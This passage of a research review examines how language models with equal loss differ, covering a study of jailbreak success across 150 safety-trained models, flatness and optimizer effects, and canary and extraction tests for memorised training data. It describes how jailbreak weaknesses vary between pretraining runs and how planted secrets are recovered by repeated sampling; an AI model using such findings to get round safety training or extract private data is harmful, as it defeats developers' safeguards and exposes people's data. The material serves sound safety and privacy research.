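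Both outliers had 410 million parameters, and their losses spiked during training. Van der Wal and colleagues used summary statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five stages. The outliers left the usual sequence of stages long before their test scores fell, but predicting a run's final performance this way required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Anyone watching the loss would have noticed these two runs, but it is harder to detect runs that differ without any sign of trouble in the loss.

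### The same safety training on 75 pretraining runs

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round that training. To find out whether a model's weaknesses come from its training data or from chance, researchers need several pretraining runs on the same data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released such runs in *DataDecide*, a study of how well small experiments predict the best data for larger models. For each of 25 data recipes, which differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, they trained three models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Each of the three used a different seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the data. For some recipes, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

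Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. They then collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the resulting 150 models. An automatic judge, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common.

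| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also do on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The new run had the larger effect in all 25 recipes, with drops ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. Which prompts a model fails to refuse therefore depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data.

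The data matter more for how often a model fails. They accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed.

Most of the weaknesses are shared between runs. Chang and colleagues tried the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model on a second model from another run on the same data. The second model failed to refuse them 93% as often as the first. Even the results of models with nothing in common correlated at 0.779, because almost all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the most effective jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues removed the part of each result that came from the difficulty of the request or the general strength of the jailbreak, on a set of 1,212 prompts, the gap between a shared run and a new one grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

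### Correcting for noise and checking the judge

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a non-refusal rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, or how closely each model's results would match a repeat of the same test. Each model's reliability was estimated by splitting its 20 responses into halves, correlating the halves, and adjusting the result upwards because each half contained only 10 responses. For twelve models trained on one recipe, the reliabilities were around 0.945. The correction raised the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for a shared run and from 0.767 to 0.811 for a new run. The gap between the two was already 0.163 before the correction, so the correction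 did not create it.

They also checked that the corrected correlation is 1 for nearly identical models. They repeated the safety training of those twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999.

The judge, WildGuard, was a bigger problem because it missed many refusals. Two authors labelled a sample of responses from the 150 models by hand and agreed with only 53% of WildGuard's non-refusal labels. Adjusting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. These errors could also inflate the main result, because two models from the same run tend to write nearly identical responses, and the judge may make the same mistake on both.

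To test this, the same two people labelled 1,200 responses from four models to 100 prompts, without knowing which model had written each response or how the judge had labelled it. Under their labels, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs (95% confidence interval: 0.036 to 0.294). Under the judge's labels for the same responses, the gap was 0.203. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the judge, but its exact size is uncertain. It also appeared with a second automatic judge, whose labels gave a gap of 0.147 for twelve models, compared with 0.173 under WildGuard's labels for the same models.

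Changing the safety data also left the gap nearly unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original data. The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. These sizes cover too narrow a range to show what happens in the largest models, and all of the models came from one family and went through the same two stages of safety training.

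### Rerunning the same seed

A seed does not fully determine a training run. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs with the same seed, code and data can differ slightly.

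Chang and colleagues measured how quickly such runs separate. After one step, the weights of two runs of a billion-parameter model differed by about 0.00025% of their overall size. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%, more than 7,000 times larger.

They also repeated one of the original pretraining runs twice in full, using the same seed, and gave the new models the same safety training. Across the three runs with that seed, the correlation of non-refusal rates averaged 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

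Two further runs each combined the initial weights of one original run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. Yang and Park likewise found that neither part of the seed determined how well their city models would do. This evidence comes from one recipe and a handful of runs, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the path a particular run happens to take.

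These extra runs also provide the best evidence about models with equal loss. The study did not match its runs on loss. Across the 25 recipes, held-out loss had a standard deviation of 0.0125 nats between seeds, so two runs on the same data would typically differ by about 0.018 nats, which is more than the 0.005 nats Yang and Park allowed when matching checkpoints. But the first same-seed rerun finished with a loss of 2.6489 nats, and the run that combined its data order with different initial weights finished at 2.6480, a difference of 0.0009 nats. After safety training, the non-refusal rates of these two runs correlated at 0.818, about the same as for other pairs of runs on the same data.

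A small difference in loss is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the match is between averages over eleven collections of text before safety training, and some collections may have differed more. When Chang and colleagues reproduced a smaller run with 150 million parameters, its final perplexity on one collection differed from the original's by 2%, which is a difference in loss of about 0.02 nats.

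### Why tiny differences grow

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this growth directly in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. (They are a different team from the one that trained models on artificial text to the lowest possible loss.) They copied a checkpoint, changed the copy very slightly and continued training both versions on exactly the same data, so any later difference had to come from how training amplified the change.

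The amplification depends partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from weight decay, each step changes the weight by roughly

learning rate × m / √v

A small difference in the weights changes the gradients, which changes both running averages, m and v. These change the next step, so the weights differ further. Dividing by √v can greatly magnify a small difference in m. If √v is 0.001, changing m by 0.0000001 changes m/√v by 0.0001. If √v is 0.000001, the same change in m changes the ratio by 0.1. Altering either running average had about as much effect as altering the weights.

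Liu and colleagues changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model by 0.001% of their overall size at step 2,000. After 200 more steps, the two versions disagreed about the most probable next token at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. The effect depended greatly on when the weights were changed. After 1,000 further steps, small changes made at step 2,000 led to about 27% disagreement, compared with 1% to 1.5% for changes made at step 4,000.

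Some of this may not show up in the loss because many predictions are close to ties. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny shift can swap which is more probable. The swap changes the loss by only 0.03 nats when one of the two comes next. But when the model writes text, one swapped word changes the context for everything after it, so small differences can lead to completely different passages.

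The small model is weaker evidence about equal loss than it seems, because the two versions' losses differed by up to 0.06 nats, more than twenty times the standard deviation that Ajroldi and colleagues found between seeds of a small model. Liu and colleagues also continued training OLMo-1B, a public model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and its versions matched much more closely, with an average difference in loss of 0.0002 nats after 1,000 steps. Even at nearly equal loss, the most probable token differed between versions about 2.3% of the time, a small but real effect on single predictions, and 36% of the passages they generated were not identical.

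The learning rate best predicted how far two versions would separate, with a correlation of 0.984 across ten checkpoints, compared with 0.640 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. Most differences between runs may therefore arise while the learning rate is high. That could help explain why rerunning safety training with a new seed changed so little in the jailbreak study, since both of its stages used very low learning rates.

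Damping the updates during sensitive periods reduced the disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83%, but raised the loss from 3.92 to 4.03 nats. Damping only makes two versions of a run agree, so both could still have the same weakness.

### Testing one checkpoint

A safety test of one checkpoint is good evidence about that checkpoint, so differences between seeds don't mislead a company that tests the exact model it releases. The results should also apply to another model built from the same pretraining run with the same safety training. They are much weaker evidence about a model from a new pretraining run, even if the data, code and loss look the same.

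A list of known weaknesses can go out of date after a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared 91 types of jailbreak and found that the most effective type on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only by a new round of safety training, but in only 27% of pairs that differed by a new pretraining run. Even larger differences between types could reverse. When one type's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from another run on the same data. A developer who patches only the worst weaknesses of one run may leave different ones in the next.

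A model's pattern of refusals can identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues used only non-refusal rates to match each of 75 models to the other model built from the same run, and 50 randomly chosen prompts gave the correct match 98% of the time. They were much less accurate at identifying the data recipe, getting 24 of 50 right.

Single checkpoints are also a poor basis for deciding which training data are safer. One model's average non-refusal rate estimated the average for its recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the time they ranked the recipes in the opposite order to the ranking based on all the models. Three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

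A developer who repeated only the safety training, even 25 times, would learn almost nothing about how much the model's particular weaknesses depend on the pretraining run. For a model with a billion parameters, safety training took about 30 GPU-hours and pretraining about 745, so 25 repeats would use about as much compute as one new pretraining run.

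## Different training recipes compared at the same loss

Nobody can pick a good seed in advance, but a developer can choose the optimizer, the model size or the amount of weight decay. If one recipe consistently produces better models than another at the same loss, developers who choose recipes by loss alone are overlooking a difference they could use to train better models.

Training recipes are hard to compare at the same loss because they rarely reach it after the same amount of training. Suppose recipe X reaches 3.0 nats after 100 billion tokens and recipe Y needs 150 billion. If researchers compare the models at 3.0 nats, Y has trained on 50% more text, which could explain any advantage it has. If they stop both runs at 100 billion tokens, X has the lower loss, which could explain any advantage of X. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces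 the loss quickly, so a short finished run can have the same loss as a longer run stopped early. When recipes differ in efficiency, no design can equalise everything, so it helps to check whether a result holds under more than one kind of matching.

### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu and colleagues, who trained models almost to the lowest possible loss, avoided part of this problem by generating their own text. The supply was unlimited, so no model could gain by memorizing a fixed training set. One dataset came from a random grammar, whose rules build each sentence from a tree of hidden symbols (comparable to "noun phrase" or "verb phrase"). Another came from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens.

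To test what the models had learned, researchers trained a linear classifier to identify a hidden symbol from a model's internal vectors. They found three ways to change the classifier's accuracy while the model's loss stayed almost the same.

When training continued after the loss had levelled off, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and by 4.0 on text from a simpler random process. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 40.4% to 50.5% among models with more than 9 million parameters, which all had nearly the same loss on the grammar text. Some of that gain may arise because larger models usually have internal vectors with more dimensions, which give a linear classifier more features to use.

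The third way was to change the training algorithm by giving one model an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on later tasks without raising its loss. The table compares this model with an ordinary model of the same size and with the look-up table of correct probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
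| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Both trained models were so close to the lowest possible loss that their predictions had to be nearly the same, yet their accuracy differed by about 7 points on both tasks. This shows that models with equal loss can differ this much, but it doesn't show that ordinary recipes produce such a gap, because no developer would train a model to be bad at later tasks. The gains from longer training are smaller but more relevant to ordinary recipes.

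### Why training might favour flat solutions

Liu and colleagues explain all three results by flatness. They measured it with the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and equals the total curvature over all directions, so a smaller trace means a flatter solution. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The trace also fell with longer training and was smaller in larger models.

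A toy example with two weights, x and y, helps explain why longer training should lead to flatter solutions. Let the loss be ½h(y)x², where h(y) is positive. Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, so the minima form the floor of a valley, and h(y) sets how steep its walls are at y. Training estimates the gradient from small batches of text, and the noise in these estimates keeps pushing x away from zero. The average loss is ½h(y) times the average of x², so it falls if y moves to where h is smaller. The weights therefore drift along the floor towards the wider part of the valley, even though every point on the floor has the same loss.

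The noise can disappear in ordinary classification once a model fits its training examples perfectly, but it persists in language modelling because even a perfect model can't be sure which plausible word comes next. Liu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple optimizer, drifts in the direction that reduces the trace fastest. The proof assumes a very small learning rate and minima that form a smooth surface. It doesn't cover AdamW, which they used to train their transformers, but the trace fell in those runs too.

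To explain why a flat solution should be more useful, Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network can do this with two hidden units that track the difference between the two counts, or with many random units whose contributions largely cancel. Both solutions are perfect on the training task, but the cancelling makes the random one sharper. They prove that the flattest solution learns the count and, with enough examples, almost certainly transfers to counting brackets in arbitrary strings. Extending this result to English would be a large step.

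### How sharpness can damage a model later

Developers rarely use a language model straight after pretraining. They fine-tune it and often compress it, and both change the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation to estimate the effect on the original loss. Let w be the pretrained weights, D the change, g the gradient of the pretraining loss at w, and H the Hessian there. Then

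L(w + D) ≈ L(w) + g·D + ½ DᵀHD

After long pretraining the gradient is small, so the middle term contributes little and the added loss is about ½DᵀHD. If |D| is the length of the change and κ = DᵀHD/|D|² is the curvature in its direction, then

added loss ≈ ½ |D|² κ

Suppose two models have the same pretraining loss, and fine-tuning moves the weights of each by a distance of 0.1. If κ is 10 for the first model and 100 for the second, loss on the original text rises by 0.05 nats for the first and 0.5 nats for the second, so the second has forgotten far more.

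Only the curvature in the direction of D matters here, and nobody knows that direction during pretraining. A model could have a large trace and still be flat in the directions fine-tuning uses. The approximation also fails if the weights move too far.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a loss of ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss and give identical outputs. But the curvature with respect to b is a², so it is 1 for the first setting and 100 for the second. A difference in sharpness therefore doesn't prove that two models learned different things, although it can still determine how much a later change to b will increase the loss.

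### Overtraining and sharpness-aware pretraining

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to many kinds of changes. The two versions were not matched on loss, but longer pretraining normally lowers the loss, so the version that did worse probably had the lower loss before tuning.

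Watts and colleagues tried to prevent this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. In a narrow valley, the gradient is large even a short distance from the floor, so SAM pushes the weights towards wider valleys. SAM needs about twice as much computation per step as AdamW.

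They pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and texts about music. They measured forgetting by the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. A model that barely learns the new task will also forget little, so they compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. The table shows three comparisons, each holding something different equal.

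| Models | Held equal before fine-tuning | Left to differ | Result with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters, many checkpoints | Pretraining loss | Amount of pretraining text | Less forgetting |
| 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on code | 192 billion tokens | Pretraining loss | Loss rose by 0.1 nats instead of 0.5 (80% less) |
| OLMo-2-1B | Starting checkpoint and 50 billion further tokens | Pretraining loss | Benchmark scores fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation |

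The comparison at equal loss is more relevant here than the 80% figure. SAM models had similar or higher loss after the same number of tokens, so SAM might have helped only by keeping them at an earlier, less fragile stage. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their loss fell to about 3.43 nats, while SAM models kept improving.

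A SAM model often needs more text to reach a given loss, but the extra text seems unlikely to explain its advantage, because extra text made the AdamW models more fragile. The comparison is good evidence that two recipes can produce models with equal loss but different resistance to change, at least at 60 million parameters.

The evidence from OLMo-2-1B is more practical, but the models are less closely matched. Watts and colleagues took a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM only for a final 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the AdamW version, but similar benchmark scores don't establish equal loss. SAM also reduced forgetting by 22% on a second mathematics dataset and by 35% on instructions. The paper describes SAM as more robust on all four datasets but later reports no improvement on the music dataset.

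A higher learning rate can have a similar effect without SAM. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss is roughly ½λx², and a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step moves x farther from the minimum, so training with a high learning rate can't settle in a very sharp valley. In the 60-million-parameter models, higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting even when they were high enough to raise the pretraining loss. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

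Watts and colleagues also checked whether curvature explains these results. They calculated ½DᵀHD for the changes that fine-tuning made. It usually overestimated the added loss, and the error grew with more pretraining or a higher fine-tuning learning rate. But the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was consistently lower with SAM. Flatness is therefore probably part of the explanation, even though the formula predicts poorly how much a model will forget.

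### Weight decay and learning new tasks

A model that forgets little during fine-tuning may still learn little from it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* studies how well models learn from fine-tuning, which it calls plasticity. The clearest example is a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, its loss was 2.6088 nats. Raising weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the loss to 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both models did noticeably better than the 0.1 model after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and 0.3 gave the best results.

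The losses in the first two cases are close but not matched. The mismatch makes the result stronger, since the models with higher loss did better. Choosing the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss would have given the worst of the three models.

The paper offers several possible reasons. With stronger weight decay, linear classifiers generally predicted sentiment and topic more accurately from the models' internal vectors, the attention matrices had a simpler structure, and training loss was closer to held-out loss. Any of these might make a model easier to adapt, but the experiments don't establish which matters. None of them measures flatness, so the results also don't show whether flatness is the reason.

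### A contrary result about flatness

If flatter models are better at the same loss, developers might use flatness to choose between models. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on four tasks from customers of the company Baseten. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with many learning rates and batch sizes, and used an AI judge to score the answers. They grouped the results by model and by whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or only a small set of added ones, which made four groups.

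Models with lower loss tended to score better in every group, with rank correlations between loss and score from −0.38 to −0.88. Flatness was a weaker predictor in every group, and in one group sharper models tended to score higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that flatness adds no reliable information for choosing between fine-tuned models on the task they were trained for.

The two studies tested different things, so this result contradicts Liu and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Liu and colleagues measured the flatness of pretrained models and then tested them on a new task. O'Neill and colleagues measured flatness after fine-tuning and then tested the models on the same task, without changing the weights again. Curvature matters in the second-order formula only when D is not zero, so there is little reason to expect flatness to help in O'Neill and colleagues' test. They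 accept that the test has no bearing on the earlier claim.

The correlations also came from models with a range of losses. When O'Neill and colleagues looked only at pairs of models whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter model had the better score in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure is from a group of 22 pairs, where the flatter model scored better in 17. The effect is weak, but it is in the direction Liu and colleagues would predict.

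Flatness better predicted how well models kept their general abilities after fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues measured these abilities with IFEval, a test of following instructions, in four models fine-tuned with AdamW and four fine-tuned with Muon, a newer optimizer. On all four customer tasks, the Muon model was flatter and scored higher on IFEval, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups scored about the same on the customer tasks themselves, and the Muon models' losses were at most 0.012 nats lower. But there are only four pairs, and the flatter model always came from Muon, so some other effect of Muon could explain the higher IFEval scores.

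Their tests of nine models before fine-tuning give another reason for caution. Flatness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with quality, but larger models were both flatter and better, and adjusting for size reduced the correlation to about 0.15. The same problem weakens Liu and colleagues' comparison of large and small models, though not their finding that one model kept improving after its loss had levelled off.

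### Muon, Adam and SGD

Muon updates a layer's weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam and its variant AdamW adjust each weight separately. Any matrix of proposed changes is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, so weak patterns in the data get as large an update as strong ones. Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether this produces better models.

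Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, pretrained small GPT-2-style models on web text and then tested them on text with typing errors, made by inserting, deleting and swapping letters or replacing them with neighbours on the keyboard. Average perplexity on this text was 37.9 with Muon and 39.7 with Adam, a difference in loss of 0.047 nats. The gap was similar, at 0.052 nats, for a model about three times as large, trained once with each optimizer.

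These experiments held the architecture, data and number of tokens equal, but not the loss. Muon usually learns faster, so its models may have been better at predicting all text, with or without typing errors. If Muon's loss on clean text was also about 0.05 nats lower, the errors harmed both models about equally. The results are a good reason to use Muon for a fixed training budget, but only weak evidence that it learns something different at the same loss.

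Ruan and colleagues do compare Adam and Muon at the same loss in a theorem about a much simpler model, a linear classifier whose classes form groups, such as a dog group with a class for each breed. Every input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b that identifies its class. The classifier learns to separate both the groups and the classes within them. With n classes per group, the ratio of the separation between groups to the separation within them is 1 + an/b for Adam and √(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon. If a = b and n = 9, the ratio is 10 for Adam and about 3.2 for Muon.

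At the same loss, Muon's classifier therefore does relatively more to tell breeds apart. The highest-scoring wrong answer is usually another breed, so its score for the correct breed leads by a larger margin, and it takes more noise to change the answer. The theorem compares the optimizers at equal loss, but it assumes a one-layer model and versions of Adam and Muon without momentum.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that learning everything at once has a drawback. In simple networks, SGD tends to learn the strongest pattern first and add others later. This can lead SGD to learn a rule that many examples share, whereas Muon may learn the examples separately.

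One experiment compared SGD with a simplified version of Muon on a network that has seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. The task was always to turn four symbols into four fixed vectors, but each kind of input encoded the symbols differently. Training used only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. Both optimizers fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network also worked on the other 35, because it had learned one shared representation of the four symbols. The two networks were closely matched on training loss, although the loss was squared error, not cross-entropy.

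A small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size gave a similar result. For steps of 3, a sequence might begin 1, 4, 7, 2. Training included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3, but not backward steps of 2. The transformer handled backward steps of 2 nearly as well as forward steps of 2 after training with SGD, but did badly on them after training with Muon.

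The findings of these papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ruan and colleagues compare Muon with Adam on language, while Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with SGD on toy tasks. SGD trains large language models poorly, so a developer choosing between Muon and Adam may not be able to get the advantage SGD showed on the toy tasks.

In both papers, the networks trained with Muon generally spread information over more independent directions. Ruan and colleagues see this as a sign of richer features, while Dragutinović and colleagues see it as a sign of memorization. Both could be right about their own data. Spreading out should help when a task contains many separate things to learn, but four symbols need only four directions, and using more suggests that the network has not learned what the examples have in common.

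Changing the data can reverse which optimizer does better. Dragutinović and colleagues lit one pixel in images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and performed better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, SGD learned the shortcut first and Muon did better.

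### Different architectures at the same loss

Architecture can have an effect similar to the optimizer's. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on later tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss. They also cite a study in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity.

The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. One version of Qwen3 has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for any one token. O'Neill and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, its loss typically matched that of an ordinary model that uses all of its roughly 8.5 billion parameters for every token.

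At that loss, the mixture-of-experts model has more than three times as much room to store information but does less than half as much computation per token, so it should be better at recalling facts and worse at reasoning. Better predictions on tokens that depend on stored facts could then offset worse ones on the rest. The fine-tuning results are compatible with this but don't test it, because the customer tasks don't score recall and reasoning separately.

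## Tests for memorised training data

A model can recall a fact without having stored any sentence that states it. If it has read in a hundred different wordings that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can probably answer a question that uses new wording, whereas verbatim memorisation is tied to one particular passage. A model overfits when its average loss on held-out data rises while its average training loss keeps falling.

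A model that has memorised training data may or may not be able to use it in a new format. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies of invented people to the training text of language models. Models trained on many paraphrases of each biography, instead of exact copies, could still supply the personal details in response to new prompts, so they had learned more than a fixed string. But on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, models that had seen questions with their answers in one format did worse on those questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

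Memorisation also doesn't require overfitting. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a random number in a small sample of financial news and trained a network on it for 40 passes. Held-out loss was lowest after the tenth pass, when memorisation of the number was also strongest. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss therefore doesn't necessarily prevent memorisation.

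### Why the loss misses memorised passages

Suppose a model memorises 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each from a training corpus of 100 billion tokens. The passages make up one millionth of the corpus. If the loss on them falls from 3 nats to 0, the mean training loss falls by 0.000003 nats, and the held-out loss need not change. The standard deviation that Ajroldi and colleagues found between seeds of a small model was about 900 times larger than this fall in training loss.

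Even heavy memorisation can be hard to detect from the mean training loss. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, totalling about 80 million tokens counting repeats, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Reducing the loss on every inserted token by 3 nats would lower the mean by only 0.0024 nats.

They also trained matching models without the insertions. With a billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the two versions scored nearly the same on general benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity was 7.43 without the insertions and 7.23 with them, a difference in loss of about 0.03 nats. The models are therefore close in general ability but not strictly loss-matched.

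### Planted random strings

Carlini and colleagues detect memorisation by planting a canary, a random string that a model could only know from its training data. Their test has four steps:

1. Write a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill in the digits at random.
2. Insert the sentence into the training text one or more times and train the model as usual.
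3. Calculate the probability that the model gives to the sentence with every possible nine-digit number, and rank the numbers from most to least probable.
4. Calculate the exposure of the planted number:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion possible numbers, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20. In one experiment, the canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

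Ranking a billion strings is slow, so testers often compare the canary with a random sample of alternatives, or fit a curve to the sample and extrapolate. Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a canary the model has not memorised lands on average in the middle of the ranking, which gives an exposure of about 1, not 0.

Some unmemorised canaries will have high exposure by luck. The chance that an unmemorised canary reaches an exposure of at least k is 1 in 2ᵏ, so about one in 32 will reach 5, and a tester who plants 1,000 canaries should expect about one to reach 10 by luck. Very high scores are stronger evidence of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues trained models to the same final test accuracy and used a search algorithm to try to recover a canary from each. They always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below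 31.

Users may never see a secret even if it ranks first. In the experiment with the nine-digit number, the model's most probable first digit was 0, but the planted number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures exposure and actual recovery separately. Exposure can detect slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the secret.

Canaries also provide some of the best evidence that models with similar loss can memorise different amounts. Carlini and colleagues planted a string of eight random words five times in a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained many models with different settings. They could extract the string from the model with the lowest held-out perplexity, but other models with similar perplexity had memorised it much less. The models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and they differed in their settings as well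 as their seeds.

A model with a lower loss can memorise less. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues used differential privacy, which caps each training example's gradient and adds noise to limit how much any one example can change the model. One model trained this way had a test loss of 1.69 and an exposure of 1.1, while a model trained with ordinary SGD had a higher loss, 1.86, and an exposure of 9.5. A third model, trained with a better optimizer and no differential privacy, had a loss of 1.17 and an exposure of 31.

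### Completing a passage

Canaries have to be in the text before training starts. To test a finished model, a researcher can give it the beginning of a passage from the training data and check whether it writes the rest. Wei and colleagues used the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt and compared the next 100 tokens the model wrote with the original.

This extraction test misses weaker memorisation. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage detectably lowered the model's loss on that passage, but exact completions became more common only at 16 copies.

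Another reason for misses is that a tester may ask only once. If a model has probability p of writing the passage in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 230 attempts have a 90% chance of at least one success.

Extraction tests can also give false positives for memorisation. A model that continues "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly has probably learned to count. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, notes that repetitive passages often get high scores because the model has learned a template. Scores were higher for passages in which the number of distinct tokens was at most 40% of the total number of tokens.

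A model can sometimes complete an unusual passage that its developers removed from the training data, which is harder to explain. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) starts with passages that one model had memorised, filters them out of the data and trains a new model. The new model can still complete some of them. One reason could be that close variants remained in the data, since a filter that looks for long exact matches will miss a copy with a few changed words.

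The paper then reports repeated pretraining runs on the same filtered data. Each run could complete a similar number of removed passages, but apart from a core set, the passages often differed between runs. Comparing only the number of completions would have made the runs look almost identical.

Fine-tuning adds another source of false positives, because the model may already have been able to predict the text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that some sequences it counts as memorised after fine-tuning had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning. The best safeguard is a control model trained on the same data without the passage. If the control also completes the passage, the other model's completion is not evidence that it memorised the passage from the copy left out of the control's data.

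### Membership inference

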